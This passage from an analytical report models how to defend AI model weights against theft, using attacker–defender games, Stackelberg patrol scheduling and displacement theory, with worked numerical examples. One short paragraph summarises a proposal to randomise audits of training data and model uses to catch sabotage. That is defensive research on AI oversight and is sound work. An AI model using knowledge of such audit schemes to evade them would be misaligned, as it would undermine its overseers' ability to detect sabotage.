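Each extra full copy makes defending less likely to be worthwhile. Suppose a thief will certainly succeed at an undefended site, and the loss is 5. Under the exponential form, a defender who protects a single site should spend 1.6 beyond the threshold, which lowers the expected loss to 1. Spending and expected loss then add up to the threshold plus 2.6, so defending is worthwhile only if the threshold is below 2.4. With two full copies, and a thief who would notice an unguarded one, the defender must pay for both thresholds, so defending is worthwhile only if each is below about 0.6.

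*Modeling a Multitarget Attacker–Defender Game with Budget Constraints* finds that a defender with a low budget should devote a larger share of it to the most valuable target. When the targets are alike, the defender can benefit from keeping secret which ones are protected. *Separation in homogeneous systems with independent identical elements* (Levitin and Hausken, 2010) considers a defender who protects only some sites against an attacker who does not know which. If three sites each hold a third of the value and have a threshold of 1, splitting the budget of 3 evenly leaves an expected loss of 0.33L. Putting the whole budget into one site lowers the expected loss to 0.24L, as long as the attacker chooses at random.

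### The costs of a large site

The calculations above give the vault the whole budget but still treat it as one small site. A site that takes over the work of three others may need more staff and buildings, and more people will have access to it.

One way to represent a system's size is to count its weak points, such as doors, servers and administrators' accounts. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) models them as a weakest-link system. In equilibrium, the defender puts the same randomly drawn amount into each weak point, and the attacker puts everything into one weak point chosen at random. Defending six weak points is then as hard as defending one against an attacker with six times the budget.

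If the defender has three times the attacker's budget, it holds out with probability 83% when there is one weak point, 50% when there are three and 25% when there are six. If every site held a full copy, merging three sites with two weak points each into one site with six leaves the probability at 25%. If the merged site has only two weak points, the probability rises to 67%. Consolidation helps by reducing the total number of weak points, which merging sites does not guarantee.

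The same reasoning applies to people with access. Suppose each employee has a 0.1% chance of stealing whatever they can reach. With 300 employees at one vault, the chance of at least one theft is 26%. Three sites with 100 employees each and a full copy at every site have the same 26% risk. If each site instead holds a separate third of the value, the expected loss is 9.5% of the total, because nobody can reach more than a third. Restricting what each employee can open at a single vault provides part of this benefit, but the partitions cost money and administrators may be able to cross them.

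In computer security data, larger organisations have more incidents. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies, describes a study of web-hosting companies in which the number of internet addresses and domains explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks. Dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. In an insurance study, revenue was the best predictor of claims.

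These findings do not show that size is a disadvantage per asset protected. If a company twice as large has twice as many incidents, merging two companies leaves the total number of incidents unchanged. But the merger does harm if an incident that would have exposed half of the assets now exposes all of them.

Some evidence also favours central control. *Centralized IT Decision Making and Cybersecurity Breaches* (Liu, Huang and Lucas, 2020) covers 504 American universities over four years and finds fewer breaches where decisions about information technology were centralised. The association was stronger at universities with a wide variety of systems. But a university can centralise decisions without moving its data to a single site, for example by imposing one security standard on twenty departments.

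### Evidence on the shape of the curve

Gordon and Loeb's 2002 model, the best-known economic model of security spending, assumes diminishing returns, meaning that each extra dollar lowers the probability of a breach by less than the one before. According to *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025), they considered two families of curves relating breach probability to spending and showed that under both a firm should spend at most about 37% of its expected loss. One family includes the ratio form with a fixed attack, and the other is exponential. Both columns of the table above are therefore consistent with diminishing returns, so that assumption alone does not settle whether to disperse a divided asset.

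Thresholds violate the assumption. In the example with one site and a loss of 5, a threshold of 2 would make it worthwhile to spend 3.6, or 72% of the loss. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) argues that large, indivisible investments such as big-data analytics cause a sudden drop in the probability of a breach, and adds a jump to Gordon and Loeb's curve. The size of any such jump in practice would have to be measured.

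The curve is hard to measure because companies often buy security after an attack, so those with more protection may appear to suffer more incidents in raw data. Gandal, Moore and colleagues found this pattern among 993 Israeli companies in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*. To isolate the effect of protection, they used whether a company had fully implemented a 2017 government directive, which they took as a sign of vigilance before the incidents. From this, they estimated that raising the number of security measures from 13 to 18 out of 20 would reduce the probability of an incident from 81% to 58% for the riskiest companies.

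That is evidence that defence works, but it is little help in determining the shape of the curve. Their main model is linear, with each measure subtracting 4.7 percentage points, so it could not have detected diminishing returns. Both forms could be fitted to the 81% and 58% figures. The estimate is also imprecise, and an "incident" included attempted attacks that a company had to handle, even if they failed.

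A more direct hint comes from the insurance broker Marsh, which compared companies' answers to a security questionnaire with their insurance claims. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that each 25% increase in the coverage of software that detects attacks on laptops and workstations was associated with a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach. Full coverage would leave 66% of the original risk if each step removes 10% of the remaining risk (an exponential curve), or 60% if each step removes 10% of the original risk (a straight line). These figures are too close to tell apart with such data. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) adds that full coverage showed the strongest results, which would also fit a weakest-link account in which attackers look for the unprotected laptop.

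The steepness of the curve also depends on the attacker. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* cites a study of Google accounts in which requiring a second proof of identity through the user's device stopped 94% of phishing attacks but only 76% of targeted ones. In the exponential form, k is therefore about half as large against targeted attacks. With the same budget, a vault could then be the better choice against ordinary criminals, and dispersal against a more determined attacker. The review also found that this kind of protection was much less effective for whole organisations than for individual accounts, possibly because companies apply it inconsistently.

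All of this evidence is weak. The studies in the review mostly report correlations between breaches and particular security measures, whereas the models need the effect of total spending. Woods and Böhme warn in *SoK* that simple statistical comparisons of security and harm can give spurious results. Insurance claims and company surveys also reveal little about attacks by well-funded states. A defender choosing between one site and several should therefore check whether the choice stays the same under a different formula. It does for full copies at risk of theft, unless the larger site adds enough new weak points to cancel the extra defence.

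## Stackelberg security games

Stackelberg security games are models of how to divide the time of a few mobile guards among many targets. The previous calculations assumed that defences stay where the defender puts them, as a wall does, and so protect only one site. A police patrol can spend some of its time at each of several sites, and a burglar who does not know tonight's route risks running into it at any of them.

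The name comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a market where a leading firm acts first and a rival responds. In the security version, the defender acts first, usually with a randomised plan, and the attacker responds. If the plan is a patrol schedule, the attacker knows how often the patrol visits each place but not where it will be on the day of the attack.

### The game and its solution

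*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) formally defines a security game. A defender has n targets to protect and fewer than n guards. The defender gives each target i a coverage probability qᵢ, the chance that a guard is there when the attack comes. In the simplest version, any guard can cover any one target, so the coverage probabilities add up to the number of guards.

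Each target has four payoffs, one for each side if the target is covered and one for each side if it is not. Covering a target must help the defender and hurt the attacker. As in the basic model, one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. For example, a terrorist group may welcome the publicity from a failed attack.

Suppose the attacker gains Vᵢ from an uncovered target and pays a penalty fᵢ at a covered one. From an attack on target i it expects

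(1 − qᵢ)Vᵢ − qᵢfᵢ.

Effort is free in this game, unlike in the basic model.

The usual solution is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Whatever plan the attacker observes, it chooses the target with the highest expected payoff for itself, breaking ties in the defender's favor. The defender chooses the plan that works best for it given this response.

### Three targets and one guard

A defender has one guard and three targets worth 10, 6 and 4. The guard stops any attack on the target it is protecting, the attacker loses nothing if an attack fails, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

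If the guard always stands at the most valuable target, the attacker takes the target worth 6. If the guard spends a third of the time at each target, the attacker chooses the one worth 10 and has an expected gain of 6.67. Covering the targets in proportion to their value, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, lowers that expected gain to 5. The most valuable target is still the best one to attack, so the defender can do better by shifting some coverage to it from the others.

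Such shifts stop helping once the attacker expects the same amount, G, from every target worth attacking. Setting (1 − qᵢ)Vᵢ = G gives qᵢ = 1 − G/Vᵢ. The three coverage probabilities must add up to 1, so

3 − G(1/10 + 1/6 + 1/4) = 1,

and G = 3.87. The guard covers the targets with probabilities 0.61, 0.35 and 0.03. The last is small because an attacker would gain only 4 from that target even if nobody ever guarded it. If it were worth 3, the defender would ignore it and divide the guard's time between the other two.

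With penalties, the same reasoning gives the general formula

qᵢ = (Vᵢ − G)/(Vᵢ + fᵢ)

for every target where Vᵢ exceeds G, and zero coverage elsewhere. The defender finds G by requiring the probabilities to add up to the number of guards.

The guard's timetable must be unpredictable. If the guard kept the same proportions but followed a fixed rota, an observant thief would take the item worth 10 on a night when the guard was elsewhere.

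The solution also depends on the guard following the plan. If illness or other duties cut coverage of the first target by ten percentage points, the attacker's expected gain rises from 3.87 to 4.87. Because the plan makes all three targets equally attractive, a shortfall at any of them gives the attacker a better option.

### Merging the three targets

The defender could instead move everything to one site, where the guard would always be present. If the guard were perfect, the attacker would gain nothing. For a less one-sided comparison, suppose that a guard who is present stops an attack with probability e. An attack on a separate target i then succeeds with probability p = 1 − eqᵢ. Unlike the ratio and exponential forms, this is linear in qᵢ, so each extra hour of the guard's time at a target lowers the risk there by the same amount.

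At e = 0.5, the best plan for separate targets is to keep the guard at the first target seven eighths of the time and at the second the rest of the time, which gives the attacker an expected payoff of 5.6. When e is 0.4 or less, the guard should always stay at the first target.

If the losses add up, the merged site is worth 20 and the attacker expects to gain 20(1 − e). If only the most valuable stolen item counts, the site is worth 10 and the attacker expects to gain 10(1 − e).

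| Chance e that a guard who is present stops the attack | Three separate targets | Merged, values add up | Merged, only the best item counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.0 | 14.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.0 | 3.9 | 0 | 0 |

If the merged target is worth the sum of its items, merging is better only when e exceeds about 0.77, because a weaker guard leaves too much at risk in one place. If it is worth only as much as its most valuable item, merging is never worse, and it is strictly better when e exceeds 0.4. Below 0.4, the guard would always stay at the most valuable target even without merging, so merging changes nothing.

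When n sites each hold an equal share of the value, the expected loss with one guard is (L/n)(1 − e/n) if the sites are separate and L(1 − e) if they are merged. Merging is therefore better when e exceeds n/(n + 1), which is 0.75 for three sites and 0.91 for ten. If every site holds a full copy, the expected loss with separate sites is L(1 − e/n), so merging is better for any e above zero.

More guards make merging more attractive if each has an independent chance of stopping an attack on the merged site. With three equal shares, adding a second guard lowers the threshold for e from 0.75 to 0.54. All these figures assume that a guard is as effective at the merged site as at a small one, but a larger building with more doors could lower e.

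### When the attacker is indifferent

In the three-target example, the defender does not care which target the attacker chooses, because the expected loss is the same for all three. The attacker's choice does matter to the defender when the two sides' payoffs differ.

Suppose the attacker loses 2 when an attack fails, while the defender still loses only what is stolen. The coverage probabilities become 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11, and the attacker expects to gain 3.33 whichever target it attacks. But the defender expects to lose 4.4 if the attacker chooses the first target and 3.6 if it chooses the third. The strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favor by choosing the third.

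The defender can avoid relying on this assumption by moving one percentage point of coverage from the third target to the first. The third then becomes the attacker's best choice, and the defender's expected loss there rises by only 0.04. But the attacker prefers the third target by just 0.06, so a slight misjudgement could still lead it to attack one of the others.

*Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that this fragility is typical of leader-follower games with finitely many options. If the leader's payoffs are drawn at random, then with probability 1 the best commitment either involves no randomising or leaves the follower with an equally good reply that is worse for the leader. Zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, are exempt. Security games have more structure than randomly drawn ones, so the theorem does not automatically apply to them, but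 the example with a penalty has the same weakness.

### When the attacker cannot see the plan

If an attacker cannot watch the guards, or does not bother to, the two sides effectively move simultaneously. In many games, this changes what the leader should do. Korzhyk and colleagues asked when moving simultaneously changes the best defence in a security game.

They found that every Stackelberg plan is also a Nash equilibrium plan if the attacker strikes one target and a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any smaller part of that set. The defender therefore need not know whether the attacker is watching. If there are several equilibria, any equilibrium plan of one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium plan of the other, so the defender loses nothing if the two sides choose different ones. In the example, the coverage of 0.61, 0.35 and 0.03 is right whether or not the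 attacker is watching.

Airport patrols meet the condition because each covers a single place, but air marshals do not because they fly complete tours and cannot guard only the outbound flight. In one of the paper's examples, a marshal must cover two targets together or neither, and the defender much prefers an attack on the first. If the attacker is watching, the marshal should cover the pair only half of the time, because more coverage would drive the attacker to the second target. The defender's payoff is then 9.5. If the attacker is not watching, the defender cannot influence the attacker's choice this way. In equilibrium, the marshal then always covers the pair, the attacker chooses the second target, and the defender's payoff is −2.

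Korzhyk and colleagues simulated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each combination of settings. With a single attack and inflexible schedules, fewer than 6% of games had a Stackelberg plan that was not also a Nash plan.

The agreement breaks down much more often when the attacker can strike several targets at once, even if schedules are flexible. Another example has one guard, three targets and two simultaneous attacks. The defender loses 11 if the first target is attacked unguarded and 10 if it is attacked guarded. For each of the other two, the loss is 3 unguarded and nothing guarded. If the attacker can observe how the guard's time is divided, the guard should spend two thirds of it at the first target, which is just enough to divert both attacks to the others, and the expected loss is 5. If the attacker can't observe this, guarding the first target has no deterrent effect and reduces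 the loss from an attack there by only 1. The guard therefore divides the time between the other two, the attacker always hits the first, and the expected loss is 12.5.

### A formula for the whole solution

Solving large security games usually requires a computer, but *Analytical Stackelberg Resource Allocation in Sequential Attacker–Defender Games* (Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott, 2025) derives explicit formulas for any number of assets, using tanks attacked by drones as an example. It also starts from an attacker who expects the same gain everywhere. This gives the coverage of every asset in terms of the coverage of the last one, in the same form as the formula for qᵢ above. The defender then only has to choose how much to cover the last asset. Depending on the sign of one combination of payoffs and attack probabilities, it is best to cover that asset as much as possible, it is best to cover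 it as little as possible, or all amounts are equally good.

The formulas are less general than they look. They treat every asset as worth attacking, so they do not allow for a minor one being left out. The attacker also chooses the attack probabilities that determine which of the three cases applies, and it does so after seeing the defence.

The conditions that keep the probabilities between 0 and 1 are also restrictive. The three-target example fails them, although it has a valid solution. In the paper's eight-asset example, the attacker gains 4 from the eighth asset if it is unprotected and 5 if it is protected. This follows because the conditions can hold only if protection helps the attacker at the last asset when it hurts the attacker at all the others. Such a case falls outside security games as Korzhyk and colleagues define them. Iqbal and colleagues acknowledge that they assume complete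 information, perfect rationality, one type of attacker and a single round of play, and they present the work as a theoretical baseline.

### Airports, air marshals and ports

Security agencies have used these games for nearly two decades. The first system, ARMOR, began scheduling road checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport in 2007. IRIS, which assigns US air marshals to flights, followed in 2009. The Coast Guard has used PROTECT to plan patrols in the port of Boston since April 2011 and later extended it to New York and other ports.

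The numbers in these models depend heavily on judgement. In *PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012), a contractor's risk analysts set the value of each target from the possible deaths, injuries and economic damage. The chance that a patrol stops an attack, which corresponds to e, depends on how long the crew stays. For simplicity, the model assumes that the attacker gains what the defender loses. It also allows for an attacker who makes mistakes, choosing better targets more often but not always. In simulations where patrols did not fully follow the plan, this version held up better than one that assumed a perfectly rational attacker.

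Attacks are rare, so the evaluations mostly measured other outcomes. *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020), written in part by people who built these systems, reviews the results. Police at the Los Angeles airport seized more firearms and drugs after they began using ARMOR, and they kept using it for ten years. The Transportation Security Administration evaluated IRIS separately and found it useful.

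The Coast Guard published more detail about Boston. Before PROTECT, patrols peaked on one day of the week and were scarce on another, and some valuable targets received fewer visits on certain days. Afterwards, the quiet day disappeared and coverage of valuable targets became more consistent. A team playing terrorists judged that deterrence had improved. Crews also reported more illicit activity without extra boats or staff; no such reports had been documented before. However, crews received better guidance on how to patrol at the same time, so the schedule may not explain all of the improvement. Boston was also a fairly easy test, since the project team chose it partly for its "relatively simple and constrained geographic properties", according to Defense Media Network.

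The best comparison comes from ticket inspections on Los Angeles trains, where offences are common enough to count. The first schedules failed because late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting the officers. The researchers then built a version that could adjust to delays and tested it against the usual practice over 21 days in 2013. Officers using it caught significantly more fare evaders. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) describes this as the largest field evaluation of security games by duration and number of officers, and describes evaluating deployed systems as a major unsolved problem until then. The test measured how many offenders the officers caught, not how many people the patrols deterred. Fare evaders also have far less reason than terrorists to study the patrols.

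Supporters often cite a saving of more than $100 million for the US government, a figure that rests on two benefit-cost studies. *Assessing the Benefits and Costs of Homeland Security Research* (2020) tested an evaluation method on ten research products for the Coast Guard. Farrow and von Winterfeldt (2020), in *Retrospective Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies*, found large uncertainties about how much the technologies reduced risk and valued relative improvements in security without knowing its absolute level. The estimated saving therefore depends partly on modelling assumptions. There is good evidence that these systems make patrols less predictable, but weaker evidence that they prevent serious attacks.

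### A proposal for AI oversight

Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose applying Stackelberg security games to AI oversight. An auditor with limited staff would randomise which training data to check for sabotage, or decide which uses of a model to test most heavily or which models to trust with which tasks. The paper does not cover weight theft and contains no experiments, but two of the difficulties it discusses also arise with theft: attackers rarely see the whole auditing plan, and the payoffs are hard to estimate.

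### How well the game fits weights

Models of fixed spending describe much of the protection around weights better than models of patrols do. Encryption and access controls work at all hours, and a developer can install the same software at every site without removing it from another. The scarce resources that move are skilled people, such as those who search networks for intruders, investigate alarms or test a site's defences.

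Their work also differs from a patrol's because an intrusion can last for months. Suppose one team searches one of three sites each week, chosen at random, and always finds an intruder who is there. A thief who needs one week has a 67% chance of escaping notice, but one who needs ten weeks has a chance of under 2%. If the team finds an intruder only half of the time, the ten-week figure rises to 16%. With the same detection rate at a single merged site, searched every week, it would be 0.1%. Occasional searches can therefore protect well against a slow thief, but only if the team finds the thief before the weights leave.

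The assumption of a single attack is harder to justify. A state that can run more than a hundred operations a year does not have to choose among three developers. If an attacker strikes all three targets in the example at once, randomising the guard's position does not help. The best plan is to keep a perfect guard at the first target, which leaves a loss of 10 if the values of the stolen items add up and 6 if only the most valuable one counts. At a merged site, the same guard would stop the theft entirely if it could handle all the attempts.

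Coverage is also less visible than at a harbour. An outsider can watch patrol boats but cannot easily tell which server logs an analyst is reading, although an employee might. The result of Korzhyk and colleagues implies that visibility matters little for a single attack and flexible staff, because the defender's best plan is the same whether or not the attacker can observe coverage. Visibility can matter a great deal when there are several attacks at once, and a developer that relies on deterrence may need to let attackers know that the searches take place.

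Finally, the defender must know what each target is worth to the attacker. It can learn this from past attacks if they are frequent. Perrault and colleagues describe an eight-month test in which rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometre in areas where a model trained on past patrols had predicted heavy poaching. Known thefts of leading models are far too few to learn from, and different thieves may want different models. If the target listed at 4 were worth 8 to the attacker, the plan would leave it almost unguarded, and the attacker's expected gain would be 7.7 instead of 3.9.

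## Attackers who move to softer targets

A patrol plan can fail badly when the defender misjudges what a target is worth to the attacker. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) models a defender who does not know which site the attacker prefers. In the model, any improvement at one site makes an attack on the others more likely. This shift from hardened to softer targets is called displacement. An earlier report with the same main title (Bier, 2005) explains the model's policy implications.

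### The model

The defender moves first and chooses how much to spend at each site i, which determines the chance pᵢ that an attack there succeeds. Each unit of spending lowers pᵢ by less than the one before, and no finite amount brings it to zero. The attacker sees every pᵢ and knows the value Vᵢ it places on each site. It then attacks once, at the site where Vᵢpᵢ is highest.

The defender knows its own loss at each site, Lᵢ, but has only a probability distribution for the attacker's values. It therefore cannot predict which site the attacker will choose, only that an attack on a site becomes more likely as that site's pᵢ rises relative to the others.

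For example, a defender has a main site, where a successful attack costs it 10, and a minor site, where it costs 2. It has no idea which one the attacker prefers, so it treats V₁ and V₂ as independent draws from the same exponential distribution. The chance that the attacker chooses the main site is then p₁/(p₁ + p₂), and the expected loss is

(p₁²L₁ + p₂²L₂)/(p₁ + p₂).

Each p is squared because a weak site is more likely to be attacked and more likely to be breached if attacked. The examples below use the exponential form with k = 1, so p = exp(−d).

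### Undefended sites and sites that are too secure

Suppose the defender has a budget of 1. If the defender splits it evenly, an attack on either site has a 61% chance of success, and the expected loss is 3.6. If the defender spends it all on the main site, an attack there has a 37% chance of success. The attacker then chooses the unprotected minor site 73% of the time and always succeeds there, but the expected loss falls to 2.5, the lowest any split can achieve. The minor site should get nothing until the budget exceeds about 1.05. With a budget of 3, it should get about a third.

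Extra defence can also increase the expected loss. Suppose the main site has a 50% chance of falling if attacked, and the defender cannot reduce that chance. If the minor site has a 72% chance of falling, the expected loss is 2.9. Cutting that 72% to 10% raises the expected loss to 4.2, even if the improvement is free, because the chance of an attack on the main site rises from 41% to 83%. Bier shows that any site, however important, can be defended too heavily relative to the others.

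Bier applies this to American counterterrorism grants. Congress guaranteed each state 0.75% of the money for state preparedness, whatever its risk, and a programme for the most threatened cities grew from seven to 80 within about a year. In the model, spending on unlikely targets wastes money and may push attacks towards places where they do more damage.

How a defender divides its spending depends on the attacker's preferences as well as its own. Mathews and Lowenberg (2012), in a paper on how homeland security affects terrorists' choice of target, model a state defending two sites against a terrorist who can also choose the scale of the attack. If the state is certain which site the terrorist values more, it spends more on defending that site, even when the state itself values the other site more.

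An opponent who reacts also changes how widely a defender should spread a fixed budget. *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting* (Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum, 2012) compares such an opponent with a threat whose probabilities are fixed. Suppose three sites would lose 10, 6 and 4 if hit, and each of six units of defence reduces the loss at one site by 1. If a storm hits the sites with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the defender should put all six units on the first site. A thief would respond to that allocation by taking 6 from the second site, so against a thief the defender should put five units on the first site and one on the second, which limits the thief's gain to 5.

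### Open and secret defence

A defender whose choices are visible can always pick the plan it would have followed in secret, so in this model openness cannot hurt it. Openness usually helps, because visible defences steer the attacker towards less damaging targets, but the gain may be small. In the two-site example with a budget of 3, the expected loss is 0.90 if the attacker can see the defences and 0.92 if it cannot. If both sites had the same loss, there would be no difference. Openness helps more when it can deter the attack entirely, as in the one-site example, where visible spending of 4 prevented the attack.

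Bier lists several situations in which secrecy may be better:

- Some defences come in whole units. An air marshal cannot be on every flight, so it helps to hide which flights have one.
- The attacker may not know where the valuable assets are. Heavy defences would point to them, while a decoy could waste the attacker's time.
- Some hackers prefer well-defended systems because breaking into them brings prestige.

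Mathews and Lowenberg also cite later models by Zhuang, Bier and a colleague. In these models, neither side knows the other's capabilities or efforts, and secrecy can be the better policy.

The main reason for a developer to disclose how it defends its weights is to deter theft. If every site holds the same model, steering a thief from one site to another doesn't reduce the damage. A developer can announce that it searches for intruders without revealing which machines hold the weights, and it can add decoy files.

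### Many similar sites

Suppose there are n identical sites and the defender loses 10 if an attack on any of them succeeds. The defender has no fixed budget and minimises its spending plus its expected loss. It cannot tell the sites apart, so each has a 1/n chance of being the target. An extra unit of defence at every site costs n, but only the unit at the attacked site helps.

With one site, the defender should spend 2.3 and accept a 10% chance that the attack succeeds. With five, it should spend only 0.7 on each and accept a 50% chance. With ten or more, it should spend nothing. In general, the defender should spend nothing once the number of sites, n, reaches kL, the loss multiplied by the effectiveness of a unit of defence.

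A fixed budget leads to a similar problem. When a budget of 3 is spread over 100 sites, an attack on any one of them has a 97% chance of succeeding.

The outcome changes if one site stands out. Bier adds a special site to the n identical ones and assumes the attacker is more likely to strike it than any other single site. Bier finds that a defender with a very large number of sites should then act as if only the special one mattered. This can hold even if losing the special site would do less damage than losing one of the others. Bier's example is a country with one large water system in the capital and many small ones elsewhere. The attacker may be as likely to strike one of the small systems as the large one, but the chance of striking any particular small one is tiny.

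Even a very large potential loss may not justify defending a site if the attacker has no special interest in it. For example, a site whose loss is 1,000 is not worth protecting if it is one of many thousands of equally likely targets. Protection is therefore worthwhile only when there are few attractive targets. This is a reason to find out what attackers want, since good intelligence can narrow many possible targets to a few likely ones.

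### Raising the attacker's opportunity cost

So far the attacker has always attacked something. Let K be its opportunity cost, or what it gives up by attacking. K can include the resources the attack uses, the expected losses from retaliation, the loss of foreign aid, and the value of attacking someone else instead. The attacker now attacks only if Vᵢpᵢ exceeds K for at least one site.

Raising K protects every site at once. Suppose there are 100 undefended sites, the attacker's value for each is drawn independently from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and a successful attack again costs the defender 10. Halving the risk by hardening would cost 0.69 per site, or 69 in total, to reduce the expected loss by 5. Raising K to 5 would also halve the risk, because there is only a 49% chance that at least one site is worth more than 5 to the attacker. With 1,000 sites, hardening would cost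 ten times as much, but K would only have to rise to 7.3. Whether raising K is cheaper in practice depends on how much it costs to do so. K would have to be higher if very large values were more common than the exponential distribution implies.

A higher K, the attacker's opportunity cost, can raise or lower the best level of defence. Consider one site worth 1 to the attacker and 10 to the defender. If K is below 0.037, deterrence is too expensive, so the defender spends 2.3 and accepts an attack that succeeds 10% of the time. At 0.037, it becomes worthwhile to spend 3.3 and deter the attack. As K rises further, deterrence becomes cheaper, falling to 0.7 at K = 0.5 and to nothing at K = 1. Bier suggests that the attacks of September 11, 2001, revealed a lower opportunity cost than Americans had assumed, which led to more spending on defence. Allies, by contrast, spend little on defending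 themselves against each other.

The threat of retaliation deters a thief of weights less than it deters a bomber, because the victim may not notice the theft or be able to prove who did it. Defenders can also deter theft by making the operation more expensive, which doesn't require identifying the thief.

### Does this favour fewer sites for weights?

The many-sites result seems to support keeping the weights in a few places if many targets are too expensive to defend. But the model assumes a single attack, while a state that wants weights can try every site and needs only one success.

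The table compares the two cases for n full copies of a model, where the theft of one or more copies causes a total loss of 10. The defender chooses the defence that minimises its spending plus expected loss.

| Sites holding a full copy | One attack: chance that a site falls if struck | One attack: total cost | Attack on every site: chance that each site falls | Attack on every site: total cost |
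|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3.3 | 10% | 3.3 |
| 2 | 20% | 5.2 | 11% | 6.5 |
| 3 | 30% | 6.6 | 13% | 9.5 |
| 5 | 50% | 8.5 | 100% | 10 |
| 10 | 100% | 10 | 100% | 10 |

The case for consolidation is stronger without the single-attack assumption. A defender facing one attack stops defending at ten sites, but at only four if every site is attacked. With three sites, defending is barely worthwhile, because there is still a 35% chance that at least one is breached.

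These thresholds depend on the loss. If the theft of a model caused a loss of 1,000 instead of 10, three sites would be well worth defending even against an attack on each, at a total cost of about 24, compared with 8 for a single site. A handful of frontier developers is therefore not "many" in the theorem's sense if a theft would be very harmful. Consolidation would still save money, but without it the defender would pay more for protection rather than leave the sites undefended.

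The argument also requires that a theft from any site does the same harm. If ten sites each held a separate tenth of the value, a single attack on an undefended site would cost the defender only 1, less than the 3.3 it costs to protect everything in one place. For the same reason, the advice to leave minor sites undefended applies only partly to weights. A developer may reasonably spend little on protecting an outdated model, but an unguarded copy of its best model would make protecting all the other copies pointless.

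### Owners who push attacks onto each other

When each site has its own owner, displacement gives owners an incentive to overspend. Suppose two owners each lose 10 if an attack on their own site succeeds and nothing if the other's site falls. The attacker makes one attack and, as before, chooses site 1 with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂). A single defender of both sites would spend 1.6 on each, leaving the attack a 20% chance of success. Separate owners spend 2.0 each, which lowers that chance to 13% but raises the combined total of spending and expected losses from 5.2 to 5.4.

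The extra spending is wasteful because part of each owner's benefit comes from diverting attacks to the other. Making the US mail more secure, for instance, may have shifted some risk to private carriers such as Federal Express. When one owner's defences divert the attacker, the other owner spends more to send the attacker back, which Bier calls a "security race". An insurer that covers many potential targets has less reason to favour such spending, since it pays whichever target is attacked.

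The waste can grow with the number of owners. Lou and Vorobeychik's *Equilibrium Analysis of Multi-Defender Security Games* models an attacker who always chooses the least protected target. In the paper's simplest model, each owner has one target and fully protects it whenever this costs less than the loss from an attack. If protection costs 1 and a successful attack costs 10, fifty owners spend 50 to prevent a single loss of 10. In a more general model, where owners also benefit from not being attacked, the ratio between the best possible total payoff and the actual one usually levels off as owners join, but the amount wasted still grows. Mathews and Lowenberg cite laboratory experiments by Cadigan and Schmitt in which players also over-invested when one player's defence harmed another.

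Some security spending weakens attackers instead of diverting them to other targets. Gaibulloev and Sandler (2019), in *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11*, contrast defensive measures with proactive ones, such as raiding or infiltrating a terrorist group. When one country weakens a group that threatens several, the others can free-ride, so countries tend to take too few proactive measures. AI developers may likewise spend too much on appearing harder to rob than their rivals and too little on exposing hacking groups that threaten them all.

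### Owners who ignore harm to outsiders

The race pushes spending up, but owners also ignore losses to other people, which pushes it down. To include both effects in the two-owner example, the table adds a loss to each owner when an attack on the other succeeds, and a loss to outsiders when an attack on either succeeds.

| Loss to the owner of the breached site | Loss to the rival | Loss to outsiders | Chance of success with separate owners | Best chance of success for everyone together |
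|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 13% | 20% |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 16% | 13% |
| 10 | 0 | 40 | 13% | 4% |
| 10 | 5 | 40 | 16% | 4% |

If the rival loses nothing, the owners over-invest only when outsiders lose less than 5, half the victim's own loss. If the rival loses more than a third as much as the victim, the owners under-invest even when outsiders lose nothing. When a theft also harms the rival, each owner ignores the harm its own weak security does to the other, and each gains less from diverting the attacker to the other.

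Developers will probably under-invest rather than over-invest in protecting their weights if a stolen model could seriously harm the public. Rival developers would also lose something from the theft. An attacker who strikes every developer cannot be diverted from one to another, which removes the main reason to over-invest.

This conclusion is uncertain because it depends on how strongly the attacker responds to differences in security. In the table, halving one site's chance of falling halves the odds that the attacker chooses it over the other. But if developers hold close substitutes, a thief who can attack only one may care about little except which is easier to rob. Suppose that halving a site's chance of falling instead cut those odds to a sixteenth. If a theft caused the rival no loss, the owners would then over-invest as long as the loss to outsiders was below 20, twice the victim's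 own loss. If the rival lost 5, they would over-invest only if the loss to outsiders was below 5. Similarity between the assets can therefore strengthen the race between owners, even though it makes a second theft less valuable.

The size of a developer's losses from a theft is also unknown. A developer whose business depends on its technical lead might lose a great deal, which would give it a strong reason to protect itself. But if the theft went unnoticed, the developer might lose few customers and little reputation, while the harm to the public would be unchanged.

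A merger between the owners would end the race, but it would not make the merged company count outsiders' losses. In the first and third rows, where the rival loses nothing, a merged company that kept both sites would let the attacker's chance of success rise from 13% to 20%. That is an improvement if outsiders lose nothing, but a serious mistake if they lose 40. If the two models were substitutes and the company moved them to one site, the chance would fall to 10%, though outsiders would benefit because a site had closed, not because there was a single owner.

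### Evidence of displacement

The best-known evidence comes from aircraft hijackings. American airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, and hijackings fell sharply. Gaibulloev and Sandler describe a 1978 study by the economist William Landes, which estimated that the detectors prevented more than 2.7 US hijackings per quarter. Landes did not examine whether terrorists had switched to other kinds of attack.

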